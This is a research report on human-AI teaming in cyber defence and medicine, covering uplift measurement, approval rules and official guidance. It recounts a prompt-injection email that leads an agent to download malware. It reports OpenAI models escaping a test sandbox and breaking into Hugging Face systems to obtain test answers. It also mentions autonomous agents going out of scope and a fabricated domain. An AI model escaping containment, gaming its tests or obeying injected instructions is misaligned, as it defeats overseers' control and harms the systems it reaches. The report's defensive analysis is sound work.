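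People and the AI were also evenly matched on the spinal X-rays, where the pair did better than either alone. On the bird task, people alone did better than the AI. In the 2024 diagnostic trial, GPT-4 scored 18 points higher than the unassisted physicians. But the gap between person and AI doesn't by itself determine whether adding a person helps. It didn't help when workers were evenly matched with Claude Sonnet, yet the reviewers of default judgments mostly beat an AI that was better than unassisted reviewers.

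People can also raise the score when they know things the model doesn't. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed a 2022 study in which people talking to a language model outscored both the model alone and people working alone. On the factual questions, participants who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to be right, though they may have done so on the harder questions. Still, the pattern suggests that much of the gain came from people answering what they knew and otherwise accepting the model's answer. That works only while people know things the model doesn't, and the advantage shrinks as models improve.

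In security work, people helped most when the AI couldn't finish a task. Testers got the AI past the dead end that stopped it when it ran alone, and a few hints helped the contest agent solve two challenges it had failed. Although a few hints were enough there, the other evidence doesn't support a general rule that people should intervene rarely. The participants who gave the inventory AI occasional instructions did slightly worse than the AI alone, and the testers who stepped in most often had the highest scores, although early success also gave them more to direct. The contest hints were better timed, because the helpers stepped in after the agent had visibly failed, whereas the inventory participants gave instructions on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything was wrong.

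Some of these successes may not last. In the fact-checking experiment with GPT-4o, the best arrangement let the AI decide the statements it was confident about and gave people the rest. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky then used their results to estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best arrangement would still send some statements to people but would barely outperform the AI alone.

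### Which gaps survive a fair comparison

Some of these gaps may have arisen because the AI working alone had a better prompt, better tools or a scoring system that suited it, rather than because of how people handle advice.

In the hacking contest, the winning agent could run commands while contestants worked through a chat window, so the result can't show how adding a person affects the same system's score.

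The penetration test was a fairer comparison because the testers and the autonomous run used the same software and model. Its ranking still depends on how much the scoring rewards depth and penalises going out of scope.

In the 2024 diagnostic trial, physicians using GPT-4 probably did score lower than GPT-4 alone, by 16 points on the medians in the table and about 14 after adjustment for differences between cases and physicians. But it's unclear from the trial how much of that gap came from the prompt, the time limit or the form physicians had to fill in. When Everett and colleagues gave other physicians a chatbot with built-in instructions and had it answer the same cases first, the gap was 2 points. Unequal prompts don't always produce a large gap, however. In the treatment trial, physicians also wrote their own prompts and scored within a point of GPT-4 alone.

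The objection is much weaker where people saw the AI's actual answer, because differences in prompting can't explain why their own answers were worse. People saw the AI's answer in the phishing trial, the electrocardiogram study and the hotel review study, as did the workers who were shown Claude Sonnet's suggestions. All of these except the phishing trial also scored people by simply counting right answers.

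The phishing result doesn't depend on the trial's points system either. Human review of the agent's flags led to an average of 0.48 more missed phishing emails and 0.46 fewer false alarms per queue. The agent alone therefore scores higher under any system that penalizes a missed attack at least as much as a false alarm, although its lead would be tiny if the penalties were equal.

The gaps in these four cases are similar. People finished about 4 percentage points below the AI on the hotel reviews, the electrocardiograms and Sonnet's items, and the phishing analysts lost 1.5 of 40 points, also about 4%. When people can see a good AI's answers, their mistakes in using them seem to lower their scores by a few points. The much larger gaps in the diagnostic trial and the hacking contest probably come more from what people could get out of the AI in the first place. A hospital or security team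 that gives its staff only a chat window still faces that larger loss.

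## What the gap means for measuring and crediting defensive uplift

Most experiments on AI assistance can't detect such losses, because they never score the AI by itself. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running such experiments. Of the 16 studies they discussed, 15 were randomised trials comparing people who had a language model with a control group, and seven examined whether a model could help someone carry out an attack.

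Governments and AI developers use these trials to judge how much AI changes what attackers and defenders can do. Defensive uplift is the improvement AI gives people who protect systems or populations. When a trial finds little of it, either the AI has little to offer defenders or they are getting little of the help it could give. A better model would fix the first problem, but not necessarily the second.

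### What a trial of 148 analysts leaves open

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) reports a two-arm trial of defenders. In July and August 2025, the alliance, a non-profit that promotes good practice in cloud security, randomly assigned 148 people with varying experience in security operations and incident response to two groups. One group investigated alerts with an AI agent made by Dropzone AI. The other used two established security products, AWS GuardDuty and Microsoft Sentinel, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025).

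Each participant investigated two simulated alerts, one for unauthorised access to files stored in Amazon's cloud and one for a series of failed logins that suggested somebody was trying stolen passwords. Analysts with the agent finished the first 45% faster and the second 61% faster. The alliance also reports that they were 22% and 29% more accurate.

The size of the accuracy gains is unclear. Virtualization Review reports accuracy of 97% with the agent and 86% without it on the first alert, and 85% and 81% on the second. Those are gains of 11 and 4 percentage points, or about 13% and 5% in relative terms, and neither pair matches the other account's 22% and 29%. The two accounts may be using different measures of accuracy, but they agree on the time saved.

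Dropzone had a stake in the result. Dropzone AI (2025) calls the study independent but says it released the study "in partnership with" the alliance. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) says that Dropzone is a corporate member that supported the project without influencing its content, and that the alliance's own analysts interpreted the data. Random assignment keeps the comparison between the groups fair whoever supports the study, but it can't show whether the agent would do as well on other alerts, and two alerts are a very small sample.

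The trial is reasonable evidence that the agent speeds up analysts on alerts like these. But it doesn't show how the agent would have scored alone, which a manager deciding whether to keep the analysts would want to know. Suppose Virtualization Review's figures for the first alert are right, and analysts scored 97% with the agent and 86% without it. If the agent alone would have scored 100%, the analysts lost 3 points that better training might recover. If it would have scored 97%, they may have just copied its conclusions. If it would have scored 90%, they added 7 points, which a company would lose if it took the analysts out of the process.

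The trial also can't support Virtualization Review's conclusion that the analysts' confidence ratings are a sign of "genuine efficiency rather than overreliance on automation". Both groups rated their confidence at 3.6 to 3.7 on a four-point scale, but an analyst could accept all of the AI's mistakes and feel no more confident than a colleague working by hand. To detect over-reliance, researchers have to look separately at the cases the AI gets wrong, as Bono did in the phishing trial.

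An AI-alone score would have been easy to collect here. Dropzone says its agent handles routine alerts autonomously, so the researchers could have run it on both alerts several times and mixed its reports in with the analysts' for grading. Two alerts would still have been too few to show how well the agent performs in general. The ALLIANCE trial of diagnostic software had the same problem, with only three cases. Recruiting more analysts makes the comparison between the groups more precise, but a better estimate of what the agent can do would require more alerts.

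### The share of available uplift realised

With all three scores, one can calculate how much of the AI's advantage reached the people using it. This is the share of available uplift realised:

share realised = (T − H) / (A − H)

When the AI alone scores higher than unassisted people, the share is 0% if having the AI doesn't change people's scores and 100% if people with the AI score the same as the AI alone. The share is above 100% if they beat the AI and negative if they do worse than they would without it.

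For the phishing trial, using the points calculated from Bono's accuracy rates and the rule under which analysts review only flagged emails, the share is

(33.5 − 29.3) / (35.0 − 29.3) = 4.2 / 5.7 ≈ 74%

So about a quarter of what the agent could have added was lost when analysts reviewed its flags. The same calculation gives very different results for other studies.

| Study | H | T | A | Share realised |
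|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, analysts review flagged emails | 29.3 | 33.5 | 35.0 | 74% |
| Phishing, analysts review everything | 29.3 | 33.0 | 35.0 | 65% |
| Diagnosis, 2024 trial (medians) | 74 | 76 | 92 | 11% |
| Treatment decisions | 35.7 | 43.0 | 43.7 | 91% |
| Penetration test | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 | 80% |
| Inventory game | 0.466 | 0.534 | 0.482 | 425% |
| Rheumatology software | 35.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 100% |

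The last two rows show how badly the ratio can mislead. In the inventory game, the AI alone averaged only 0.016 more than people alone, and dividing by that difference turns a modest gain into 425%. If the AI had averaged 0.470 instead of 0.482, the share would have been 1,700% with no change in how well people did.

The rheumatology result is more misleading because it looks reasonable. The software alone and the physicians who used it both scored 1.7 points below the unassisted physicians. Dividing one difference by the other gives 100% for a tool that came with a small loss. The ratio has its intended meaning only when A is clearly higher than H.

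"Clearly" has to allow for chance. In the 2024 diagnostic trial, the available uplift was estimated at 16 points, with a confidence interval of 2 to 30. Even if the physicians' 2-point gain were exact, it could be anywhere from 7% to 100% of the available uplift. In the treatment trial, the interval for the available uplift included zero, so the ratio has no useful upper limit. The 91% in the table is best read as meaning that physicians scored about as well as the chatbot.

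Rearranging the formula shows another weakness:

share realised = 1 − (A − T) / (A − H)

A lower unassisted score raises the share, even if people with the AI fall just as far short of the AI alone. Suppose the unassisted phishing analysts had scored 20 points instead of 29.3, while the other two scores stayed the same. The share would rise from 74% to 90%, although reviewing the agent's flags would still lower the score by 1.5 points. A vendor could therefore inflate the share by recruiting a weak control group.

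A better model can also lower the share while making defenders safer. If a new version of the phishing agent scored 38 alone and analysts using it scored 34.5, the analysts would score one point higher than before, but the share would drop to 60%. The share is useful for deciding whether to spend money on a stronger model or on helping people use the one they have, but it should be reported with the three scores used to calculate it.

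### Three ways to credit defenders

Help for defenders is a reason to release a model that could also help attackers, and developers already make that argument without quantifying the help. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends a level of protection against theft for models that could greatly assist cyberattacks, and Google considers stricter levels unwarranted, partly because of "the potential for automated cyber-defense". In August 2026, when OpenAI couldn't rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the company's most serious level of hacking ability, it said that such models should help defenders find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises reports on whether the benefits of the company's models justify their risks. How much weight these benefits deserve depends on whether the developer uses the score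 of the AI alone or that of experts working with it.

The cautious choice is the assisted score, which measures what people have achieved with the AI. A model that scores well on a benchmark improves a company's defences only once someone connects it to the company's systems, decides what it may do and acts on what it finds. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, used models and coding agents to look for mistakes in the set-up of its own cloud systems. The methods that took more human effort, such as building an automated test or having a person guide the search, gave more conclusive and useful results. This is one organisation's experience and not a controlled comparison, but it illustrates that a model's value to defenders depends on the work people do with it.

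However, an assisted score may only reflect how untrained people used an early product. Most of the physicians given GPT-4 in 2023 had little practice with it, and other physicians later came much closer to the AI's solo score when they used a redesigned chatbot. Researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed also listed users' varied and changing skill with AI among the threats to their studies. A government that credited defenders with such a score could underrate the defence they would have after a few weeks of training.

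Researchers can measure the AI-alone score soon after a model appears, and the score doesn't depend on who volunteered for a trial. It is also the right score where the AI acts alone, as Microsoft's agent does when it closes a report it classifies as harmless.

The AI-alone score can overstate the protection that defenders actually have. A company whose analysts still sort every email by hand and score 29.3 gets no benefit from the phishing agent's score of 35.0. The AI-alone score isn't a safe upper limit either, since people can add to what the AI does. In the penetration test, most people with AI got further into the network than the AI did alone.

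The remaining option is to use whichever score matches the way defenders will work. In the phishing trial, that means 35.0 points where the agent's verdicts stand without review, 33.5 where analysts check what it flags, 33.0 where they check everything with its help, and 29.3 where the company hasn't adopted it. For a whole industry, an assessor can take an average weighted by how common each arrangement is. If 60% of companies had no agent, 30% had analysts check its flags and 10% let it work alone, the average uplift would be

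0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 4.2 + 0.1 × 5.7 ≈ 1.8 points

Crediting every company with the AI-alone score would give 5.7 points, and using the assisted score would give 4.2. With these invented proportions, the companies that haven't adopted the agent affect the result more than the choice between the two scores does. Even 1.8 may be too high, because attackers who can choose their targets will look for companies without the agent.

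This approach is harder to apply because it requires a score for each arrangement and a check on which one customers actually use. A vendor has an incentive to describe the arrangement that scores best, and Microsoft's guidance is inconsistent about whether an analyst reviews a verdict before the agent acts on it.

New models pose a further difficulty, since nobody has yet run a trial with people. An assessor could estimate the assisted score by borrowing a share from an older study:

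estimated T = H + share realised × (A − H)

For a new phishing agent that scored 38 alone, the 74% share from Bono's trial would give analysts about 35.7 points, while the 11% from the diagnostic trial would give 30.3 and the 91% from the treatment trial 37.2. A share borrowed from another trial is therefore reliable only to the extent that the old set-up resembles the new one.

All of these rules involve some judgement, but the most defensible is to match the score to the deployment, using the assisted score where people make the decisions and the AI-alone score where they don't.

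### The same choice on the attackers' side

An assessor also has to choose a score for attackers, where the choice can matter even more. Zhang and colleagues report a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy for biology novices using language models. That figure appears to be an odds ratio, since accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. The study was also small. Ten people without science backgrounds answered all the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with and without the models, and another 47 did the programming tasks.

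The gap between novices using the models and the models alone varied by test. On a molecular biology test, the novices scored 25% and the models alone scored 49%. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, the novices scored 42% and the models alone scored about 60%. On a broad exam called Humanity's Last Exam, the novices outscored the best model alone, 28% to 21%. However, some participants found questions from that exam online, which may have helped them.

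Zhang and colleagues suggest that the novices fell short partly because they relied too little on the models. About 83% of the novices with models tried to verify what the models told them, and deferring more to the models was associated with better scores. The novices' results are a poor guide to what attackers could do, because an attacker can easily learn to copy the model's answer more often.

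The trial that Aguirre and colleagues ran at RAND for the UK's AI Security Institute gives a more reassuring impression. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted three simulated cyberattacks, half of them with AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with technical backgrounds. Most of the uplift estimates were not statistically significant. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those had to follow up at least three times.

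RAND reports no score for the same models working alone, so the uplift may have been small because the models couldn't carry out the attacks or because the participants couldn't get them to do it. Sperisen and colleagues reported that Claude Code later succeeded on the same challenges, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because both the models and the tools had changed. It does show how quickly an assisted score can go out of date. Their result describes AI as of April 2026, so when RAND published its trial of human participants on 28 May, the trial's uplift already understated what attackers could do with AI.

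Benchmarks can instead overstate what people can do with a model when a task requires physical skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 5.2% of novices with language models completed the main sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The models had done well on biology benchmarks, but in the laboratory they often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and the novices still had to learn to handle the equipment. Crediting these novices with the models' benchmark scores would have greatly overestimated their ability.

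### How mixed measures can reverse the verdict

A hypothetical example with invented numbers shows what happens when an assessor uses different kinds of score for attackers and defenders. Suppose a company's software has 100 flaws, and attackers can use only the flaws that they find and the company hasn't fixed. Both sides have the same model. The attackers let it run by itself, but the company requires a person to approve each step, so the company fixes fewer flaws in time.

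If the flaws that attackers find are unrelated to the ones the company fixes, then

usable flaws = 100 × share attackers find × share left unfixed

| Scores used | Attackers find | Company fixes | Usable flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side has AI | 20% | 40% | 12 |
| Assisted scores for both | 30% | 50% | 15 |
| AI-alone scores for both | 60% | 75% | 15 |
| Assisted for attackers, AI-alone for the company | 30% | 75% | 7.5 |
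| AI-alone for attackers, assisted for the company | 60% | 50% | 30 |

The last row describes what really happens in this example, where AI raises the number of usable flaws from 12 to 30. But an assessor who took the attackers' score from a trial of people with chatbots and the company's score from a benchmark would get 7.5 usable flaws and conclude that AI had made the company safer.

Using the same kind of score for both sides avoids that reversal, but it still gives 15, half the true number. To treat both sides alike, an evaluation therefore has to score each one according to how it will actually use the model. In this example, that means an AI-alone score for the attackers and an assisted score for the company.

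The calculation assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, which is unlikely when they use the same model. At the other extreme, both might find the flaws in the same order. The attackers would then have nothing to use in the first four rows, because the company would already have fixed everything they found. In the last row they would have 10 usable flaws, and the mixed measure would still not show that danger.

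Real attackers may well have more freedom than defenders to let an AI work alone. In the penetration test, the AI running alone often went out of scope, which a paying client would object to but a criminal might not care about. But attackers also face constraints, including models that refuse their requests and the risk that a clumsy agent exposes them. An assessor would need evidence about how attackers work, as well as how defenders do.

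### How developers' safety frameworks define uplift

Developers' frameworks already mix the two kinds of measure. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for what a model could help someone do or could do by itself. For biological and chemical weapons, the "High" threshold is meaningful help for novices compared with the tools available in 2021, which is close to T minus H. The cybersecurity threshold is closer to an AI-alone score, because a model reaches "High" if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target.

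OpenAI's planning follows the same pattern. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that the company's models improved from 27% on capture-the-flag challenges in August 2025 to 76% that November, and says OpenAI is preparing as though each new model could reach "High". The definitions of levels such as "High" may change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework.

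Google uses "uplift" for both biological and cyber threats and measures it against a world without generative AI. A model meets Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons if it significantly helps people with basic technical training. For new kinds of weapons, Anthropic considers whether a model could stand in for scarce experts, and gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline.

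These baselines matter as much as the choice between assisted and AI-alone scores. The control group in the Cloud Security Alliance trial had 2025 security products. Suppose attackers and defenders would each score 20 with 2021 tools, 30 with 2025 tools and 40 with a new model. An assessor who measured attackers against their 2021 score and defenders against their 2025 score would find twice as much uplift for attackers, although both sides had made the same progress.

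None of these thresholds measures help for defenders, and their wording leaves a lot to judgement. Google's cyber threshold, for example, is "sufficient uplift" to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' then-current frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Without those conditions, even a perfect measurement of uplift can't settle whether a model has crossed a threshold.

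The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, advises companies to work out which steps hold attackers back and where AI could help with those steps. Assessors could do the same for defenders. If a company takes weeks to approve and install each fix, a model that finds flaws twice as fast will add little protection.

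## Where to put people in AI-run defence

If people must approve all of the AI's work, the AI has to wait for them. A security team can instead have people review only part of the work, step in occasionally, or check afterwards. Each arrangement leaves the team open to different human errors.

| What people do | Human errors that matter most | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every output | Accepting wrong answers, rejecting right ones, getting tired | Phishing analysts who checked every email scored 33.0 points; the agent alone would have scored 35.0 |
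| Review only what the AI flags | Dismissing real threats | Analysts dismissed 12% of the real phishing emails the agent had flagged |
| Decide the cases the AI is unsure about | Being wrong on the hardest cases | Choosing between people and AI by confidence rarely beat the better of the two |
| Steer the AI occasionally | Stepping in at the wrong time, or believing the AI when it reports a dead end | A few hints helped a hacking agent solve two more challenges |
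| Audit a sample after the AI has acted | Overlooking a mistake, or finding it too late | None of the trials tested this |

Having people approve every AI decision gives them a chance to stop any mistake, but it takes the most time and gives them the most opportunities to overturn a correct answer. Having them review only flagged items suits a team whose main problem is false alarms rather than missed attacks. If people review only the cases the AI is uncertain about, they never see its confident mistakes.

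Occasional steering depends on someone noticing that the AI needs it. In the penetration test, Yu and colleagues counted 243 interventions that restricted or stopped the AI, and about 200 of them were the tester's own idea rather than a reply to the AI. A team that waits for the AI to ask for help would miss most of these interventions.

Audits are better at finding repeated mistakes than rare ones. Suppose auditors check a random 2% of the alerts an AI has closed, and recognise every mistake they see. If the AI makes n mistakes, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. That is 98% for a mistake repeated 200 times, but only about 10% for five missed attacks. Auditors should probably judge each alert before seeing the AI's verdict, since false verdicts misled many of the phishing analysts.

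### When approval pays

An approval step is worth having if the expected loss from the AI errors it stops is greater than the expected loss from the right actions it blocks or delays, plus the cost of the reviewer's time. Let A be the share of the AI's proposed actions that are right. The reviewer stops a share s of the wrong actions and blocks a share b of the right ones. Four costs matter:

- W, the loss when a wrong action goes ahead
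- B, the loss when the reviewer blocks a right action
- D, the loss from delaying a right action that the reviewer then approves
- R, the cost of the reviewer's time for each proposal

For each proposed action, approval saves (1 − A)·s·W on average. It costs A·b·B in blocked actions, A·(1 − b)·D in delays, and R in time. So approval pays when

(1 − A)·s·W > A·[b·B + (1 − b)·D] + R

If W and B are equal, and delay and review are free, this becomes the earlier break-even rule for accuracy. In security, W and B are seldom equal, so approval can be worthwhile even when it makes decisions less accurate.

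Two hypothetical cases with invented numbers illustrate this. In both, the AI is right about 980 of 1,000 proposed actions. The reviewer stops 10 of the 20 wrong ones but also blocks 49 of the 980 right ones, so review lowers accuracy from 98% to 94.1%.

In the first case, the AI proposes closing a routine alert about a banned browser extension on one laptop. If the AI is wrong, the extension stays there until the next scan. In the second, it proposes shutting down a server that takes customers' orders. If the AI is wrong, the company loses sales needlessly.

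| Per 1,000 proposed actions | Hypothetical: closing a routine alert | Hypothetical: shutting down a production server |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by stopping 10 wrong actions | 10 × $200 = $2,000 | 10 × $100,000 = $1,000,000 |
| Lost by blocking 49 right actions | 49 × $30 = $1,470 | 49 × $10,000 = $490,000 |
| Lost by delaying 931 right actions | $0 | 931 × $200 = $186,200 |
| Cost of 1,000 reviews | 1,000 × $5 = $5,000 | 1,000 × $20 = $20,000 |
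| **Net effect of approval** | **$4,470 lost** | **$303,800 saved** |

The company should let the AI close the alerts on its own but require approval for the shutdowns, even though the AI is equally accurate on both tasks, and so is the reviewer. If a needless shutdown cost $50,000 instead of $100,000, requiring approval would lose money on shutdowns as well as alerts.

A fast-moving attack can also make the approval step a bad choice. Suppose the server is infected with ransomware, which encrypts a company's files and spreads to other machines while the server stays on. If blocking a correct shutdown costs more than about $16,200, the company saves money by removing the step.

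Alerts that could be real attacks are harder to judge than browser extensions, because a missed attack is expensive but very rare. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement from one security centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. If an AI missed one attack in ten there, it would miss one per 100,000 alerts. If a person reviewed every alert the AI closed, at $5 a review, and recognised half the missed attacks, catching one would cost about $1 million. The paper also cites an average cost of $4.88 million for a data breach. On these figures, reviewing every closed alert saves money only if a missed attack has at least a one-in-five chance of becoming an average breach.

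A team can estimate s and b by slipping harmless test cases with known answers into the reviewer's queue, much as Bono did with phishing emails. If a reviewer stops none of the planted errors, s is zero and requiring their approval can't be worthwhile, however harmful a wrong action would be.

### What analysts do in working security centres

Field evidence is thin. Of the 87 core studies that Ndichu and colleagues reviewed, only a small subset tested a system in production.

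Banstola and colleagues studied an arrangement close to having people approve everything. Their AI companion could read the university security centre's systems but not change them. Between late April and the end of July 2026, six analysts used it on 108 tickets, mostly with GLM-4.7-Flash, a model small enough to run on the centre's own hardware. The analysts reused the companion's text in most of their final reports, but they agreed with its verdict on only 67% of tickets and kept its recommendation on 69%.

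On 34 tickets, the analysts deleted the companion's recommended action and filed the report without one. They never added an action of their own. Local knowledge explains some of this. Of the 40 alerts the companion called uncertain, analysts closed 26 as harmless. Fifteen of those came from one rule, which flags devices that appear to be using a tunnel, a way to make a private computer reachable from the internet. A tunnel can signal an intruder, but the analysts knew that students at the university often set them up.

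However, nobody independently checked whether the alerts that analysts closed were harmless. Whenever analysts changed the recommended actions, they chose to do less, as hurried or overconfident analysts would also do. The phishing analysts dismissed some real threats this way, and the analysts in the field study may have done the same.

The analysts did catch one fabrication. The companion had named a suspicious domain that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result, and an analyst found the mistake by asking where the domain had come from. But the analysts sent the companion follow-up messages on only 17 of the 108 tickets, and one caught error doesn't show how many others they missed.

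Analysts had used the companion on only three tickets in about four weeks before it began attaching screenshots of the pages it had consulted. In the last four weeks measured, they used it on 48% of the centre's tickets. The researchers made other improvements in that time, so the screenshots may not explain the whole rise. But the screenshots do let a reviewer check a claim against its source without repeating the search, which makes a real review much less work.

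Google's study of incident summaries is more favourable to people and AI working together. *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) involved 18 of the company's security analysts and 50 real incidents, and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, which many later models have surpassed. In 211 comparisons, analysts preferred the original human summary to the AI's 61% of the time. They cited factual errors by the AI in 42% of comparisons and missing details in 35%.

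Analysts then edited some of the AI's drafts. Two colleagues who hadn't taken part in the earlier experiments preferred the edited drafts to the original human summaries in 77% of 150 comparisons. Because people alone had also beaten the AI alone, this looks like complementarity. It fits the pooled experiments, where adding an AI helped most when people were already better than the AI.

The comparison probably favoured the edited drafts, though. Analysts had written the originals during their ordinary work in 2022 and 2023, while the participants had a list of what a good summary should contain and knew that researchers would study the result. The participants also wrote 67 summaries from scratch under the same conditions. Comparing the edited drafts with these would have been fairer, but the final reviewers compared them with the originals.

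Editing a draft took an average of 250 seconds and writing from scratch took 310, but the difference could be due to chance. Kramer and colleagues warn that tired reviewers may let some of the AI's errors through, and suggest that the reviewers' colleagues regularly check a sample of finished summaries. One participant pointed out that automation also takes away a chance to step back and check that the investigation has answered all its original questions.

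When free to choose, analysts seem to prefer help with evidence to a verdict from the model. CSIRO (2025), Australia's national science agency, analysed more than 3,000 questions that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire asked GPT-4 over ten months. Only 4% of the questions asked for a direct answer, such as whether something was malicious. This shows how analysts liked to work with an older model, but we can't tell from it whether their verdicts were better than the model's would have been.

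### Reasons to keep people that accuracy trials don't measure

In a survey by Yu and colleagues, 85% of 167 people with penetration testing experience thought a person would still be necessary even if an AI could do all the technical work by itself. Those who did could give up to two reasons. About 66% chose controlling risks and safety limits, 54% chose checking results, and 41% chose making attack decisions and understanding the environment. One respondent's team had slowed its move to full automation because current models could be very aggressive and hard to control.

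The survey measures opinion, some of it from people whose jobs are at stake. The respondents were volunteers, and about 96% of the responses came from internet addresses in mainland China. Wanting a person involved "to some extent" also fits any of the five arrangements.

The most popular reason is hard to reconcile with the researchers' own trial, in which most of the people supervising an AI went outside the authorised scope. In one session, the AI refused to test out-of-scope networks, but out-of-scope actions occurred later. Yu and colleagues recommend enforcing the limits in software, for example with network controls that block unauthorised targets. People would still set the limits but would not have to watch every command.

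There are stronger reasons to keep people, though each depends on what the person can actually do.

Attackers can manipulate what the AI reads. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by Australia's cyber intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, and its counterparts in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, gives the example of a phishing email containing instructions that cause an email-monitoring agent to download malware. A person reading the same email wouldn't follow those instructions. But a reviewer who reads only the AI's summary gets a description of the email that the attacker has influenced. The reviewer needs the original evidence, and time to read it, to protect against this kind of attack.

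An experienced analyst might also notice an unfamiliar attack that looks harmless to an AI trained on older ones. The trials mostly used known kinds of problem, so they offer little evidence either way. But an analyst who has just approved the AI closing a thousand alerts, without finding a mistake, may not notice anything unusual about the next one. Analysts who stop investigating routine alerts may also get out of practice. To catch unfamiliar attacks, a team might do better to have some analysts hunt for intruders without the AI than to have all of them approve its work.

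Local knowledge settled the tunnel alerts at the university, but a team could put that fact in the AI's instructions once instead of having analysts apply it 15 times. Some of the university's analysts wrote their own instructions for the companion, mostly about how to investigate and lay out a report. On tickets where they used them, a median of 98% of the draft matched the final report, compared with 70% under the original instructions. The analysts chose which instructions to use, so the gap isn't a reliable estimate of the instructions' effect. Some knowledge is harder to write down, such as which manager is travelling this week, but a contractor who reviews alerts for dozens of companies may not have it either.

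Somebody also needs the authority to take a company's systems offline and must answer for doing so. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) places accountability for outcomes with the human defender. But naming a responsible person doesn't give that person the time, information or power to refuse. The penetration tester who picked an out-of-scope network from the AI's list had formally approved the action. A reviewer in that position can be blamed for a mistake they had little chance of preventing.

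### What official guidance allows

Current guidance makes roughly the same distinction as the two hypothetical cases. The Australian Signals Directorate's advice on cyber defence recommends human approval for "high impact or state-changing actions" and limiting autonomous actions to those that are narrow, preapproved and reversible. The agency also expects AI to carry out several response plans at once during an attack, at machine speed, while people oversee the high-impact decisions.

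The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners is stricter. It advises organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to require human approval where errors would do serious harm, such as before resetting a system or deleting critical records. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, whose standard covers government AI in general, also accepts a "human-on-the-loop" model, in which the AI runs by itself while people watch and intervene when needed.

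These rules leave some common cases unclear. Closing an alert is narrow and easy to reverse, but it also changes a ticket's state, so a cautious reader could conclude that it needs approval. A wrong closure can be reversed only if somebody notices it, which may not happen until an attacker has done damage. The approval condition is a more useful test because it depends on how much harm a wrong closure is likely to cause.

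The guidance also focuses more on the harm from wrong actions than on the harm from delaying right ones. Requiring approval for every server shutdown would be a mistake during a ransomware attack at three in the morning. Preapproval can solve much of this problem. A company could decide in advance that the AI may disconnect any employee's laptop, but may shut down the order server only if it detects files being encrypted. People would still make the judgement, but before the attack, when they have time to think.

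The joint guidance recommends that agents stop and call a human reviewer when they are uncertain, but also that designers or operators, not the agent, decide when approval is necessary. These recommendations conflict somewhat, because a rule based on the AI's own confidence partly hands that decision back to the AI, which is often confident when it is wrong. It makes more sense to have fixed rules that require review for actions that could cause serious harm, and to treat the AI's uncertainty as an additional reason for review.

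An approval rule also works only if the AI can't get around it. OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, left their intended test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in other software to reach the internet. They then got into the systems of Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, to find the solution to their test. OpenAI had deliberately left off the safeguards that normally restrict such behaviour. After the incident, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated its advice in July 2026 to isolate agents, keep the ability to halt them, and give them more autonomy only as confidence in the controls grows.

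The Australian Signals Directorate also suggests buyers ask AI vendors how they prevent "automation bias", its term for analysts trusting the AI too readily. A convincing answer would include the share of planted errors that analysts stopped and the share of correct actions they blocked.
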